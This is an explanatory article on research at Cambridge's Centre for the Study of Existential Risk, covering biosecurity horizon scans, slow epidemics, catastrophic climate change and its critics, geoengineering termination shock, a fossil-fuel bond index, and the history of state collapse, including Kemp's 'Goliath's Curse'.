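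The 2017 participants expected platforms to matter most after more than ten years, but the world needed them in three. The 2020 scan also placed replacement organs from gene-edited pigs more than ten years away, but surgeons in Maryland gave a patient a pig's heart in January 2022. He lived for two months, so routine use may still be far off. Participants in the two scans seem to have been better at choosing subjects than at predicting when they would matter, although nobody has published a full count of hits and misses for either list.

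The participants also agreed much less than a shared list suggests. In the first round of the 2017 scan, their agreement scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Wintle and colleagues called this "substantial", which overstates it. The agreement was too strong to be chance, but a different group could easily have chosen a different list of 20. Half of the 2020 participants were new, and their list differed considerably from the 2017 one.

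The 2017 scan deliberately omitted the extreme danger from a few malicious people with access to powerful tools, because specialists already knew about it.

### Eighty questions for Britain

*80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) reports on a third exercise, which was meant to identify what the British government needed to find out. Forty-one experts from universities, government and elsewhere consulted another 168 people and proposed 450 questions. In July 2019, 35 of the experts met in Cambridge and reduced the list to 80.

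Eighteen of the questions were about disease, 17 about governance, 15 about invasive species, 13 about misuse, 11 about communication and behaviour, and 6 about bioengineering. Biological security, on this view, includes much more than stopping pandemics. The 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock killed nobody but cost over £8 billion, and ash dieback, a tree disease, may cost £15 billion over a century.

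One question was how Britain could enforce quarantine and get people to comply. Covid-19 appeared about five months after the workshop, before researchers had time to answer it. Other questions were about what would allow a bird flu virus to start a human pandemic, which Smith, a co-author, had wanted to know in 2015.

The group included no specialist in laboratory safety, which is odd after the argument over H5N1. Kemp and colleagues also admitted that they had taken no specific steps to find neglected questions about unlikely but enormous disasters. They suggested that a future exercise could appoint people to challenge the majority, which would have been worth doing in this one, since the centre exists to study such disasters.

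### Governing biology outside the big laboratory

Lalitha Sundaram works on how to regulate new biotechnology, including synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. Before joining the centre, she helped plan how an engineered biological test for arsenic could move from the laboratory into use, according to CSER (2022). Such a test could help people in Bangladesh and India avoid contaminated wells, but Wintle and colleagues cited it as a useful product that European rules might hold back. A regulator who thinks only about catastrophe may overlook the harm caused by such delays.

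Do-it-yourself biology presents the same choice. In 2015 a volunteer group in Oakland, California, raised money from the public to develop a cheap way of making insulin. Patients who can't afford commercial insulin might benefit greatly, or might inject a drug nobody had tested properly. A rule that only large institutions can afford to follow would end the project without making those institutions any safer.

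Sundaram took part in the 2020 scan and the 80 questions, which both looked for gaps in the rules. "Cloud laboratories" run experiments for customers over the internet, so the people doing the work may not know its purpose. Many safety rules also rely on lists of named organisms, although the danger comes from what an organism can do. A virus built from parts of several others may not match any name on the list, while a harmless relative of a dangerous microbe may be strictly controlled.

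When Kemp and colleagues wrote, 183 states had joined the treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty has no inspections to check that they comply. Negotiators tried to add some, but the attempt collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

### Epidemics that people miss

Sundaram also questions the assumption that a catastrophic disease must be sudden. She called her talk at the centre's 2022 conference "AIDS and Other Chronic Diseases as GCRs" (global catastrophic risks). She has a good case. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people, four times the threshold Bostrom and Ćirković suggested for a global catastrophe. HIV can live in a person for years without causing obvious illness, and it had spread across several continents before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. A health service that looks for sudden clusters of sick people could miss the next slow epidemic.

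In 2025 the centre's researchers proposed a stricter benchmark, the death of a tenth of humanity. AIDS has killed about a twentieth as many people as that, and it did not bring down civilisation. It is still a catastrophe, even though it built up over 40 years, and one of the 80 questions is how to detect slow epidemics such as HIV sooner.

Freya Jephcott, who works on field epidemiology (investigating outbreaks where they happen), spoke about "public health's problem with normalcy" at the 2024 conference. According to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), she discussed why people struggle to perceive slow-moving threats. A hypothetical rural clinic sees many fevers every rainy season. Its nurse has no laboratory, so she treats each patient for malaria and records malaria. If a new disease causes a tenth of the fevers, the records show a slightly bad year for malaria.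 Nobody has been careless, but the capital has no reason to send an investigator.

Charlotte Hammer studies epidemics in places where conflict, disaster and displacement occur together. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists her as an assistant professor specialising in health security. War can close clinics and interrupt vaccination, and a flood can then drive families into a crowded camp where everyone shares the same water. Each problem makes the others worse. The hazard may be an old, treatable germ, but exposure and vulnerability have risen sharply. The people best placed to report an outbreak may also have fled.

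Software could help with some of this. The 80 questions include how new technology could raise the alarm earlier and whether social media could provide a warning. An AI system might spot a pattern across a thousand clinics that a nurse at one clinic could not see. But if it were trained on the invented clinic's records, it would learn to label the new disease as malaria, and a camp without a clinic would have almost no records to train it on. AI would be more useful alongside better tests and people on the ground than as a replacement for them.

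### Natural outbreaks or engineered ones

Effective altruists who work on pandemics tend to concentrate on engineered ones. Their best argument is that humans have survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that one will wipe us out in any given century must be low. That record offers little reassurance about a virus designed to kill. The tools for designing one are getting cheaper, and if extinction matters far more than any recoverable disaster, it is worth spending a great deal of money to reduce even a small chance of it.

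*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) starts with an American estimate that accidents in research on potential pandemic viruses have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a global pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, for a total of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year, or about 1.6 to 55 per cent over a century. This is the chance of a pandemic, not of extinction, and the range is too wide to base a budget on.

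One argument for the public-health approach is that outbreaks happen every year, so researchers can find out which warning systems work and why people ignore them. They can't do this with an engineered pandemic that has not happened. The approach would also bring most of its benefits even if no attack ever came. And doctors would probably first see an engineered virus as a few puzzling cases, perhaps in a clinic like the imaginary one above.

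The two groups overlap more than this contrast suggests. Rees also fears an engineered pandemic, and researchers from FHI took part in both horizon scans. They differ mainly over how much weight to give extinction and how far ordinary public health would help against a deliberate attack. Public health would help a good deal with detection and treatment, but it would do little to stop an attacker from obtaining the virus. To prevent that, governments need controls on laboratories and on companies that make DNA to order.

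## Climate change and food

Heat alone is very unlikely to kill everybody. Research from 2010 suggested that heat stress would become a serious problem for some regions after about 7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and for most of the world's population after about 11°C. That much warming would require either high emissions far into the future or a climate that responds much more strongly than scientists expect. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in thirty from engineered pandemics.

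The centre's researchers have asked whether climate change could help cause a global catastrophe even if it could never kill everyone directly. Beard and colleagues took up this question in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2021. They wrote that many people call climate change an imminent threat to humanity, but that nobody had a way to check the claim.

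### From failed harvests to failed states

Beard and colleagues wanted climate researchers to copy the scientists who studied nuclear winter in the 1980s. Those scientists first showed that a nuclear winter was possible, then worked out how many explosions it would take. Climate researchers could likewise describe how a climate catastrophe might happen and work backwards to the conditions that would produce it. Beard and colleagues used the centre's 2018 classification to look for critical systems that might fail together.

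Beard and colleagues' main example is a loop they call a "global systems death spiral". Warming damages ecosystems, and farms lose pollinators, fertile soil and reliable water. Food becomes scarce and expensive, which can cause unrest and weaken governments. Weak or warring governments stop protecting forests and fisheries, so ecosystems deteriorate further and the next harvests are worse.

Such a loop grows without limit only if each unit of damage to harvests eventually causes at least one more through politics and ecosystems. If each unit causes only half a unit more, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, so the loop at most doubles the original damage. Beard and colleagues showed that the links exist but did not measure their strength.

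The link from climate to war is probably the weakest. Studies of climate and violence have given mixed results, and they suggest that climate affects local fighting and personal violence more than wars between countries. No one had rigorously assessed the effect on the risk of nuclear war, which would matter most.

Decades of rising yields also complicate the link between warming and hunger. If better seeds and irrigation raise a region's harvest from 100 to 150 and warming then cuts it by a fifth, the region still harvests 120. Average food supply could therefore keep growing in a warmer world, as many forecasts project. But people starve in bad years and in places that cannot afford imports, so there could still be terrible famines even when average supply is healthy. It is harder to see how those famines would bring down the food system everywhere, unless several large producers lost their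 harvests at once and others banned exports.

### *Climate Endgame*

The centre's best-known work on the subject is *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda for catastrophic climate change published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Luke Kemp of CSER led a group of eleven that included several prominent climate scientists and a researcher from FHI. They thought the usual definition of existential risk, which refers to humanity's long-term potential, was too ambiguous for science, so they offered their own working definitions.

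| Term | Meaning in *Climate Endgame* |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Average warming of 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The probability of losing at least 10 per cent of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
| Global catastrophic risk | The same, but with a loss of 25 per cent |
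| Societal collapse | Political fragmentation or state failure, with a fairly rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the society's identity |
| Extinction threat | A plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of human extinction |
| Endgame territory | Warming and social fragility that are probable enough, together, to make climate change an extinction threat |

A famine that killed a billion people would count as decimation but not as a global catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary and that words such as "plausible" are vague.

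"Climate Endgame" argues that researchers have neglected warming above 3°C. Text-mining studies, one of which Kemp co-wrote, found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mention such temperatures less often than their likelihood would justify, and that coverage has shifted over time towards warming of 2°C and below. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 9 per cent discussed the more extreme effects in any depth. The IPCC had published fourteen special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change.

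Kemp and colleagues suggest two reasons why scientists have studied higher levels of warming less. Governments set a goal in Paris of limiting warming to 1.5–2°C, so scientists studied that range, and climate scientists tend to avoid sounding alarmist. Climate change as a whole is better researched, and Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, call it one of the most empirically well-studied risks.

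*Climate Endgame* gives four reasons to worry. Climate change contributed to the fall of some past societies and to all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Many smaller stresses could combine until whole systems fail together, as banks did in 2008. And a hotter planet could make it harder to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

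About 30 million people live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. These places cover 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land, mostly in the Sahara. The paper estimates that by around 2070, about 2 billion people would live in places this hot. Many of these places are in countries that are already politically unstable, though nobody knows which countries will be unstable in 2070.

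The figure of 2 billion counts people living in the heat, most of whom would not die of it. It depends on a scenario called SSP3-7.0, in which emissions keep rising and the population grows rapidly. Kemp and colleagues call the scenario "medium-high" in one place and "middle-of-the-road" in another. Climate researchers normally use "middle-of-the-road" for a different scenario with much lower emissions.

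### Four questions and four horsemen

The research agenda has four parts. The first covers how far the Earth could change and whether warming could cause a mass extinction. Some changes would be very hard to reverse. Modelling suggests that about 2°C of warming could trigger the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and that 6°C to 9°C could eventually cause enough ice loss in East Antarctica to raise sea level by more than 40 metres. In another simulation, a type of low cloud that cools the planet breaks up when carbon dioxide gets high enough, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues describe such effects as largely speculative.

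The second question is how climate change could kill or sicken very large numbers of people. They expect four main causes, which they call the "four horsemen": famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes. Their clearest figures are for food. In the leading maize-growing regions, the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year rises from 7 per cent with 2°C of warming to 86 per cent with 4°C.

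The third is how societies might make the damage worse. A cyclone that destroys power lines does more harm if a heatwave follows before engineers can repair them, because people can't run fans. Bans on food exports could then spread hunger far beyond the area the cyclone hit. The last part of the agenda would combine all this in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". Economists built detailed models to understand the 2008 financial crisis, and Kemp and colleagues suggest adapting some of them to find out which countries would run short of food or fuel after a standard set of imagined disasters. They also want the IPCC to write a special report.

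### Are the hottest scenarios realistic?

The journal printed several letters in reply. In the most important objection, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but thought scientists already gave it plenty of attention. They counted how often the IPCC's recent reports on the effects of climate change mentioned each scenario. About half of the mentions were of the scenario with the highest emissions, which many researchers now consider implausible.

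They also called SSP3-7.0 implausible, because it assumes a world in 2100 that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. They preferred SSP2-4.5 as a plausible high case. The IPCC gives it a very likely warming range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C by 2100, and economic models of that much warming put the damage at 2 to 15 per cent of world output. Even in a pessimistic economic future, income per person would more than double in most countries.

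In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that emissions as high as those in SSP3-7.0 "appear unlikely", but argued that the same temperatures could still occur if the climate responded more strongly than expected or if emissions continued for longer. However, emissions after 2070 cannot affect temperatures in 2070, so the figure of 2 billion now looks more like a bad-case estimate than a forecast.

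The planet's response deserves more weight. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, and *Climate Endgame* gives an 18 per cent chance that it is above 4.5°C. Since there were about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is roughly:

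Warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

If the concentration settled at 450 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C would produce about 2.1°C of warming, and a sensitivity of 4.5°C about 3.1°C. Fairly strong cuts in emissions could therefore still lead to what Kemp and colleagues call extreme climate change, although some of the warming would come long after 2100. The range for SSP2-4.5 allows for this uncertainty and leaves about a 5% chance of more than 3.5°C this century. Lower emissions make warming of 4°C or 5°C much less likely but don't rule out 3°C.

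Kemp and colleagues are right that counting scenarios does not measure how much research exists on collapse. Predicting crop yields under the highest emissions does not show what would happen if several governments failed in a world that hot. Burgess and colleagues are also right that exaggerated emissions have distorted a good deal of other research.

The economic forecasts are less reassuring than they look. Farming makes up only about 4 per cent of the world economy, so a model that valued food at today's prices would record the loss of half the world's harvest as a 2 per cent fall in output, even though billions of people would be starving. A model can forecast average incomes fairly well and still leave out that kind of disaster.

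Kemp and colleagues also replied that catastrophe does not require extreme warming, because things could go wrong in any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the ways people react. If each layer independently had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and one failure were enough to cause it, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If all five layers had to fail, it would be one in ten billion. The true chance must lie somewhere between, since high emissions make bad impacts more likely but a sturdy society can survive them. The 99 per cent is an assumption, so these figures are not estimates, but they show how much the risk depends on the connections between layers.

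### Whether talk of catastrophe does harm

Burgess and colleagues warned that predictions of doom can do harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Matthew Connelly had written about this history before he became the centre's director. Kemp and colleagues replied that predictions of nuclear winter had strengthened the disarmament movement, and that deliberation by citizens could guard against harsh policies.

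In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, other critics worried that the agenda might make climate change look unsolvable and discourage people from acting (Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga, 2022). Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that studies comparing hopeful and frightening messages have had mixed results. One of the articles their critics had cited found that worry was the strongest predictor of support for climate action. This does not prove that frightening people would persuade them, since worried people may already be inclined to support action, but it is evidence against the idea that fear generally paralyses people.

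Disaster researcher Ilan Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, welcomed the agenda but said that it overlooked older work on rare disasters, such as the theory of "normal accidents", which explains how complicated systems fail. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, agreed that this research had a long history but said that few of these older studies considered human extinction.

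The lawyers J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig wanted a new scientific agency to assess extreme climate change, because the IPCC works slowly and by consensus. Kemp, Xu and colleagues accepted this criticism of the IPCC in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), but doubted that other countries would trust an agency tied to one government. They also rejected any suggestion that experts should plan unpopular measures, such as forced relocation, without democratic control.

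### Food that does not need a harvest

Asaf Tzachor, who worked on both the 2021 climate paper and the study of volcanoes, has looked for ways to feed people when crops fail. In 2021 he and two colleagues argued in Nature Food for foods such as spirulina and chlorella (microscopic algae), protein from fungi, and insect larvae. People can grow these in closed containers, where drought, frost and crop pests cannot reach them. Small units could also operate near the people they feed, so a blocked port or export ban would matter less.

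Energy is the main limit on growing algae for food under electric light. An adult needs about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. If one-fortieth of the electricity used to light a tank of algae ends up as food energy, feeding one adult would take more than 90 kilowatt-hours a day. The world generates only about 10 kilowatt-hours a day per person, so using all of it would feed roughly one person in nine and leave no electricity for other needs, such as hospitals and pumps.

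Algae in sunlit tanks get their light for free, but they would grow poorly if a volcanic eruption or nuclear war darkened the sky. Fungi and larvae can grow in the dark but need sugar or plant waste, which would be scarce after a failed harvest. The Stanford reactor that makes protein from waste methane would avoid both problems if it can be made profitable.

Algae are much more promising as a supplement. Producing ten grams of dried spirulina a day would take only about 1.4 kilowatt-hours on the same assumption, and would provide some protein and iron. That could help a great many malnourished people now, and would give companies a reason to build the equipment before a disaster. Few companies will build it merely as insurance, because wheat and beans are far cheaper in an ordinary year. People would also have to be willing to eat larvae.

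### Cooling the planet, then stopping

If emissions fall too slowly, governments may be tempted to cool the planet directly. One method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect sunlight much as particles from a large volcanic eruption do. Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp examined the dangers in *A fate worse than warming?* (2021). According to a summary of the work by Kemp and colleagues, the largest danger appears to be termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the spraying stopped.

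Stopping the spraying is dangerous because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Suppose greenhouse gases have risen enough to warm the world by 3°C, but spraying holds the warming at 1.5°C. If the aircraft stopped flying for good, much of the other 1.5°C would arrive within a decade or two. Farmers and ecosystems would have far less time to adapt than if the same warming had built up over a century.

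A short interruption would do little harm, because some particles would remain in the air until flights resumed. Several countries could also keep spare aircraft. Termination shock would therefore require something that stopped the whole programme for years, such as a world war or a collapse of governments. The shock would then probably worsen an existing catastrophe rather than start one.

Tang and Kemp conclude that spraying might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst outcomes worse. What a government should do therefore depends on its attitude to risk. *Climate Endgame* recommends considering the "minimax" rule, which ranks policies by their worst possible result and would count heavily against spraying. But the rule ignores probability, so it would reject a policy that almost always saved millions of lives if its worst case, however unlikely, was slightly worse than that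 of doing nothing.

### Lending to fossil-fuel companies

Research at Cambridge has also targeted the financing of new coal, oil and gas projects. An investor who buys a newly issued bond lends the company money that it can spend on a power station, whereas the money paid for an existing share usually goes to another investor rather than the company. About 90 per cent of new finance for fossil-fuel expansion comes from loans and bonds, according to the University of Cambridge's *Bond Index*.

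Many pension funds track a bond index, a published list that sets how much of each bond to hold, instead of choosing bonds one by one. In April 2025 the University of Cambridge said no off-the-shelf fund let investors track the global market in corporate bonds without financing fossil-fuel expansion. It chose the data company Bloomberg to provide an index that would let them do this.

The index has since launched. It starts from a standard list of bonds from financially sound companies. It excludes energy companies that are not clearly phasing down fossil fuels, and excludes or reduces the share of banks and insurers that support fossil fuel expansion, according to the pensions publication IPE. Applying the rules to banks matters because an oil company that cannot sell bonds may borrow from a bank that can.

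Feder credits the project to a CSER researcher, but it was not solely the centre's work. The University of Cambridge places the researchers in its Department of Land Economy, while P4NE's *Cambridge 1.5°C-aligned corporate bond index* places the team at Jesus College. In *Unpicking Cambridge’s new fossil fuel expansion index*, an episode of Peter Findlay's podcast for Net Zero Investor, Atharva Deshmukh interviewed Ellen Quigley of Land Economy, who also advises the university's chief financial officer, and Lily Tomson of Jesus College.

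The university planned to invest up to £200 million using the index. The United Nations staff pension fund had said it would put up to $500 million of its $88 billion, about 0.6 per cent, into a strategy of this kind, but at the launch it had not confirmed that it would use the Cambridge index. Three other large pension funds supported the research. When Cambridge chose Bloomberg, IPE reported that none of them had publicly committed to using the resulting index.

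Other investors can still buy the bonds that the index leaves out, so its effect depends on how much it raises the companies' borrowing costs. If a company borrows £1 billion and its interest rate rises from 5 to 5.1 per cent, it pays an extra £1 million a year, which would rarely stop a profitable gas field. If far more investors avoided the bonds, borrowing might become expensive enough for companies to cancel some projects, especially coal and gas power stations that are only just worth building and would otherwise run for decades.

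## The history of societal collapse

Food, trade and government have never failed across the whole world at once, but hundreds of individual states have ended. These states are the closest thing researchers have to data on how large societies fail, so the centre studies ancient kingdoms as well as risks in the coming century. Luke Kemp, who led the work on *Climate Endgame*, helped build a database of former states and then wrote a history of collapse.

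### How many times Rome fell

Counting collapses is difficult because a state can end while most of its people carry on much as before. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* dates the end of the western Roman Empire to 476, the year of the Germanic invasion and the last western emperor, Romulus Augustulus. The eastern empire, with its capital at Constantinople, lasted until 1453.

Under the strictest definition CSER uses in its database, a state terminates when it loses its sovereignty and political independence for more than 25 years, roughly a generation. The Western Roman Empire ended once under this definition, in 476.

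If collapse means a rapid, large and lasting loss of population, institutions or economic complexity, then 476, when the last western emperor fell, is a poor date for the collapse of the western Roman Empire. Italy's new rulers kept the Senate and much of the Roman administration. Towns and trade shrank over several generations, and Britain had lost most of its town life and coinage decades before 476. A historian using this definition might count several regional collapses, or decide that the decline was too slow to count as a collapse.

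Someone who treats the eastern and western Roman empires as a single state would not record an ending in 476. In 1204, Crusaders captured Constantinople and partitioned the empire, and Greek rulers did not retake the city for 57 years. Under the 25-year rule, the empire therefore ended in 1204, unless the Greek government that survived in exile was still the same state.

The number of states counted as having collapsed could depend heavily on whether the definition includes conquest. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30 per cent of the simulated states broke down from within, after their populations outgrew the supply of elite positions, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If real history had the same proportions, a list of 300 states that ended would include only about 90 that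 collapsed from within. Conquest can be as deadly as collapse, but it can also leave farms and towns working under a new ruler.

### Whether states grow frail with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues asked whether a state's risk of ending changes as it gets older. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to patients and engineers apply to machines. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that had lasted that long ended soon afterwards.

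A civilization's risk of collapse could change with age in several ways, which *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* illustrates with animals. Most humans survive until late in life, when their risk of death climbs. House sparrows face about the same risk at every age, and most clams die young. Samuel Arbesman had earlier studied 42 empires and found that, like the sparrows, they faced about the same risk at every age.

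Scheffer and colleagues studied far more cases. Their Mortality of States database (MOROS) covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). They also used Seshat, a historical database with 291 societies. In both, the risk that a state or society would end rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level.

The table shows what this means for two invented groups of states.

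| Age | Still standing if the risk is always 0.5% a year | Still standing if the risk rises steadily from 0.2% to 0.8% a year by age 200, then stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 61% | 70% |
| 200 years | 37% | 37% |
| 400 years | 13% | 7% |

The same share of states in both groups has ended by 200 years, so researchers need to know the whole spread of lifespans to tell the groups apart. More than a third of the states in each group last longer than 200 years, so that age is not a fixed limit. In humans, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives much past 100. The risk for states levels off, which is why a few can last for millennia.

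Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, thinks events such as conquests and droughts are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on the condition of the society they strike. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest may be an example. Scheffer notes in *Anticipating societal collapse; Hints from the stone age* that the central Mesa Verde region was losing people by the mid-1200s, well before the great drought that began in the late 1270s. Pueblo societies had also taken longer to recover from each successive crisis. In the image Arnscheidt and colleagues use, the valley was getting shallower, so the ball took longer to roll back to the bottom.

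The study does not establish why older states are more fragile. The possible causes Scheffer and colleagues suggest are environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. All of these can build up over two centuries, so the timing alone doesn't show which are responsible.

### States that left no record

A kingdom that lasted eight years may have left no ruins or chronicles, so historians may not know it existed. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that databases such as Seshat may therefore over-represent long-lived states. It uses the lifespans of premodern states to show how statisticians can allow for this bias.

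The bias could make states appear to age when they don't. Suppose that 1,000 states face a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year. About 118 of them will end within 25 years. If half of those left no trace, historians will know of 59 early endings among 941 states, or 6 per cent, instead of the true 12 per cent. The risk will then seem to double after year 25, although it hasn't changed. This could explain a rise in risk over the first few decades more easily than one that lasts two centuries, because a state that survived for 150 years is much less likely to vanish from the record.

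A different kind of selection may explain why the risk levels off. If fragile states end early, most old states were sturdy from the start, though each could still be weakening. But this effect lowers the measured risk at greater ages, so it can't have produced the earlier rise.

The dates are also uncertain, so Scheffer and colleagues used ranges of estimates. CSER planned to ask experts to check the dates and add missing states. It also planned to label each ending as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a change of dynasty. Without those labels, the database shows how long states last, but not how often societies collapse.

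### *Goliath's Curse*

In *Goliath's Curse: The History and Future of Societal Collapse* (2025), Kemp offers an explanation for why older states were fragile. According to Penguin, the book draws on the lifespans of more than 440 societies over the last 5,000 years. Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" and calls a society organised by domination a "Goliath", after the biblical giant whom a shepherd killed with a stone.

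Kemp argues that for most of human history, people lived in fairly equal groups of hunter-gatherers and could walk away from a bully. *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, an interview in the German newspaper taz, summarises his book and lists three things that made domination possible: resources that somebody could seize, weapons that a few people could monopolise, and land that was hard to leave. Stored grain is an example of the first, since a ruler can find it, measure it and take a share every year.

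He also blames the people who rise to the top. He told taz that about 1 per cent of people meet the clinical criteria for psychopathy, compared with roughly 3 to 21 per cent in parliaments and boardrooms. That range is wide, so the true figure is very uncertain.

Rulers then take more and more of what everyone produces. Elites become hated, officials become corrupt, and the society damages the land it depends on. The "curse" is that the inequality that made the Goliath rich eventually leaves it unable to survive a drought or an invasion that a more equal society might have survived.

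In *Humanity's Endgame*, the journalist Henry Wismayer (2025) describes Kemp showing him some of his evidence at the British Museum. They saw a pair of skeletons from Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, a cemetery more than 13,000 years old where at least 38 of the 64 people buried showed signs of violent death. They also saw a cast of the Palette of Narmer, a carved stone from about 5,000 years ago that shows the first king of Egypt raising a mace over a captive. Kemp called it "the first depiction of how states are made".

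These objects support the argument less than they seem to. The people at Jebel Sahaba died thousands of years before the first states, so their deaths show that mass violence does not need a Goliath. The palette was royal propaganda, so it is good evidence that Narmer wanted people to think he ruled by force, but weaker evidence of how he came to rule. The 2023 study does not directly test the theory either, because Scheffer and colleagues analysed how long states lasted, not how unequal they were.

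### When collapse helped people

If states mostly served their rulers, ordinary people may have lost little when those states fell. Kemp argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people, and that the surviving laments tend to come from elites who had lost their privileges. According to *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare*, a review in the Australian church magazine Insights, one of his examples is Cahokia, a mound-building society in North America about a thousand years ago. After an initial shock, people reorganised from the bottom up.

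He is surely right that the written record is biased towards people who could write. But Cahokia left no written records, so archaeologists have to infer from remains whether its people were better off after they dispersed. Survivors can also be better off because others died. If a famine kills a third of a population, the survivors have 50% more land per person. The famine was still a disaster, even though the survivors' children may be taller and healthier.

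Kemp doesn't think a collapse today would bring similar benefits. Farmers who fled ancient tax collectors could usually grow or gather their own food, but most people now depend on power stations, factories and ships. Kemp regards the modern world as one interdependent Goliath whose fall would be fatal, according to Monitor.hr's *Nema bijega iz Matrixa*, a summary of a Croatian review. He told taz that nowhere is completely safe from dangers such as climate change, nuclear weapons and the loss of industrial infrastructure to a cyberattack or solar storm.

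He still rejects fatalism. Asked about activists who prepare for a collapse they consider inevitable, he approved of their efforts to build communities, which he said was how people had historically tried to survive disasters. But he thought they were wrong to accept collapse instead of trying to prevent it.

### What reviewers made of it

Several scholars who study collapse praised the book. The historian Walter Scheidel called it the book on the subject that he "had always hoped someone would write", according to Penguin's *Luke Kemp*, and the archaeologist Eric Cline also recommended it. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, called it "a comprehensive overview", according to Penguin Random House's *Luke Kemp*. The publisher chose these endorsements, so they show that serious scholars respect the book but not how many accept its argument.

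Independent reviews were more mixed. The Irish Times called *Goliath's Curse* (2025) "powerful if uneven". One critic quoted on Book Marks noted Kemp's admission that the first section contains a lot of educated guesswork. The critic also thought his thesis "begins to fray badly" later on, and complained that readers end up with the progressive orthodoxies of Western universities. The guesswork matters because Kemp's claim that domination was a late invention depends on the first section's account of the distant past.

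Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, admired Kemp's clear framework and his scepticism about progress and technological fixes. Smaje, who advocates small farms and shares that scepticism, was a sympathetic reader. Otchere (2026), in *'Goliath's Curse'*, found Kemp's account of how states began debatable and said Kemp offered no way forward.

That last complaint is too strong, since Kemp recommends wealth taxes and citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on policy. But Ed Simon, in the New York Times, found Kemp's prescriptions "too general to be comforting", and Kemp calls taking power from demagogues and sharing it out a "Herculean task".

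### Ancient states and an industrial economy

The ancient world may be a poor guide to the present one, even if Kemp is right about it. Premodern states depended mainly on farming, and a bad harvest could empty the treasury. Modern states can borrow money, import food and vaccinate their people. They also face much less danger of annexation, which ended most of the states in the simulation.

Modern data don't show a single pattern of ageing. *Cliophysics*, an analysis of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of a change of system started high, fell, levelled off and then rose again. Other countries followed different patterns. A change of political system is not the same as the end of a state, but the result is a reason not to apply the premodern curve to any modern country. Even if the curve did apply, it would give little cause for alarm about the United States,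 which at 250 years old would already have reached the level part.

In the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, Scheffer said that modern societies can't expect to be immune to mechanisms that shaped states for millennia. He thinks that perceived unfairness and scarcity, made worse by extreme weather, could still lead to discontent and violence. Kemp makes a similar argument about inequality, and adds that the differences between the modern and ancient worlds mostly make a collapse more dangerous.

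This answer is reasonable, but it combines two kinds of evidence. History supports the claim that inequality and competition between elites can weaken a state. The claim that a global collapse would be far deadlier than earlier ones comes from reasoning about supply chains and weapons, and earlier collapses cannot confirm it.

### Recovery

Past collapses did not stop people from building large societies again. New kingdoms formed in the former western provinces of Rome, and the descendants of the Pueblo farmers still live in the Southwest. Some states also survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves, according to the University of Exeter's announcement.

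This record is somewhat reassuring if, like Bostrom, one counts only permanent losses as existential. Suppose historians listed 100 regional collapses and found that people had recovered from every one. Under the statistical rule applied to laboratory infections, the true rate of failure to recover could still be as high as 3 in 100. That limit would hold only for collapses like those on the list, none of which was global.

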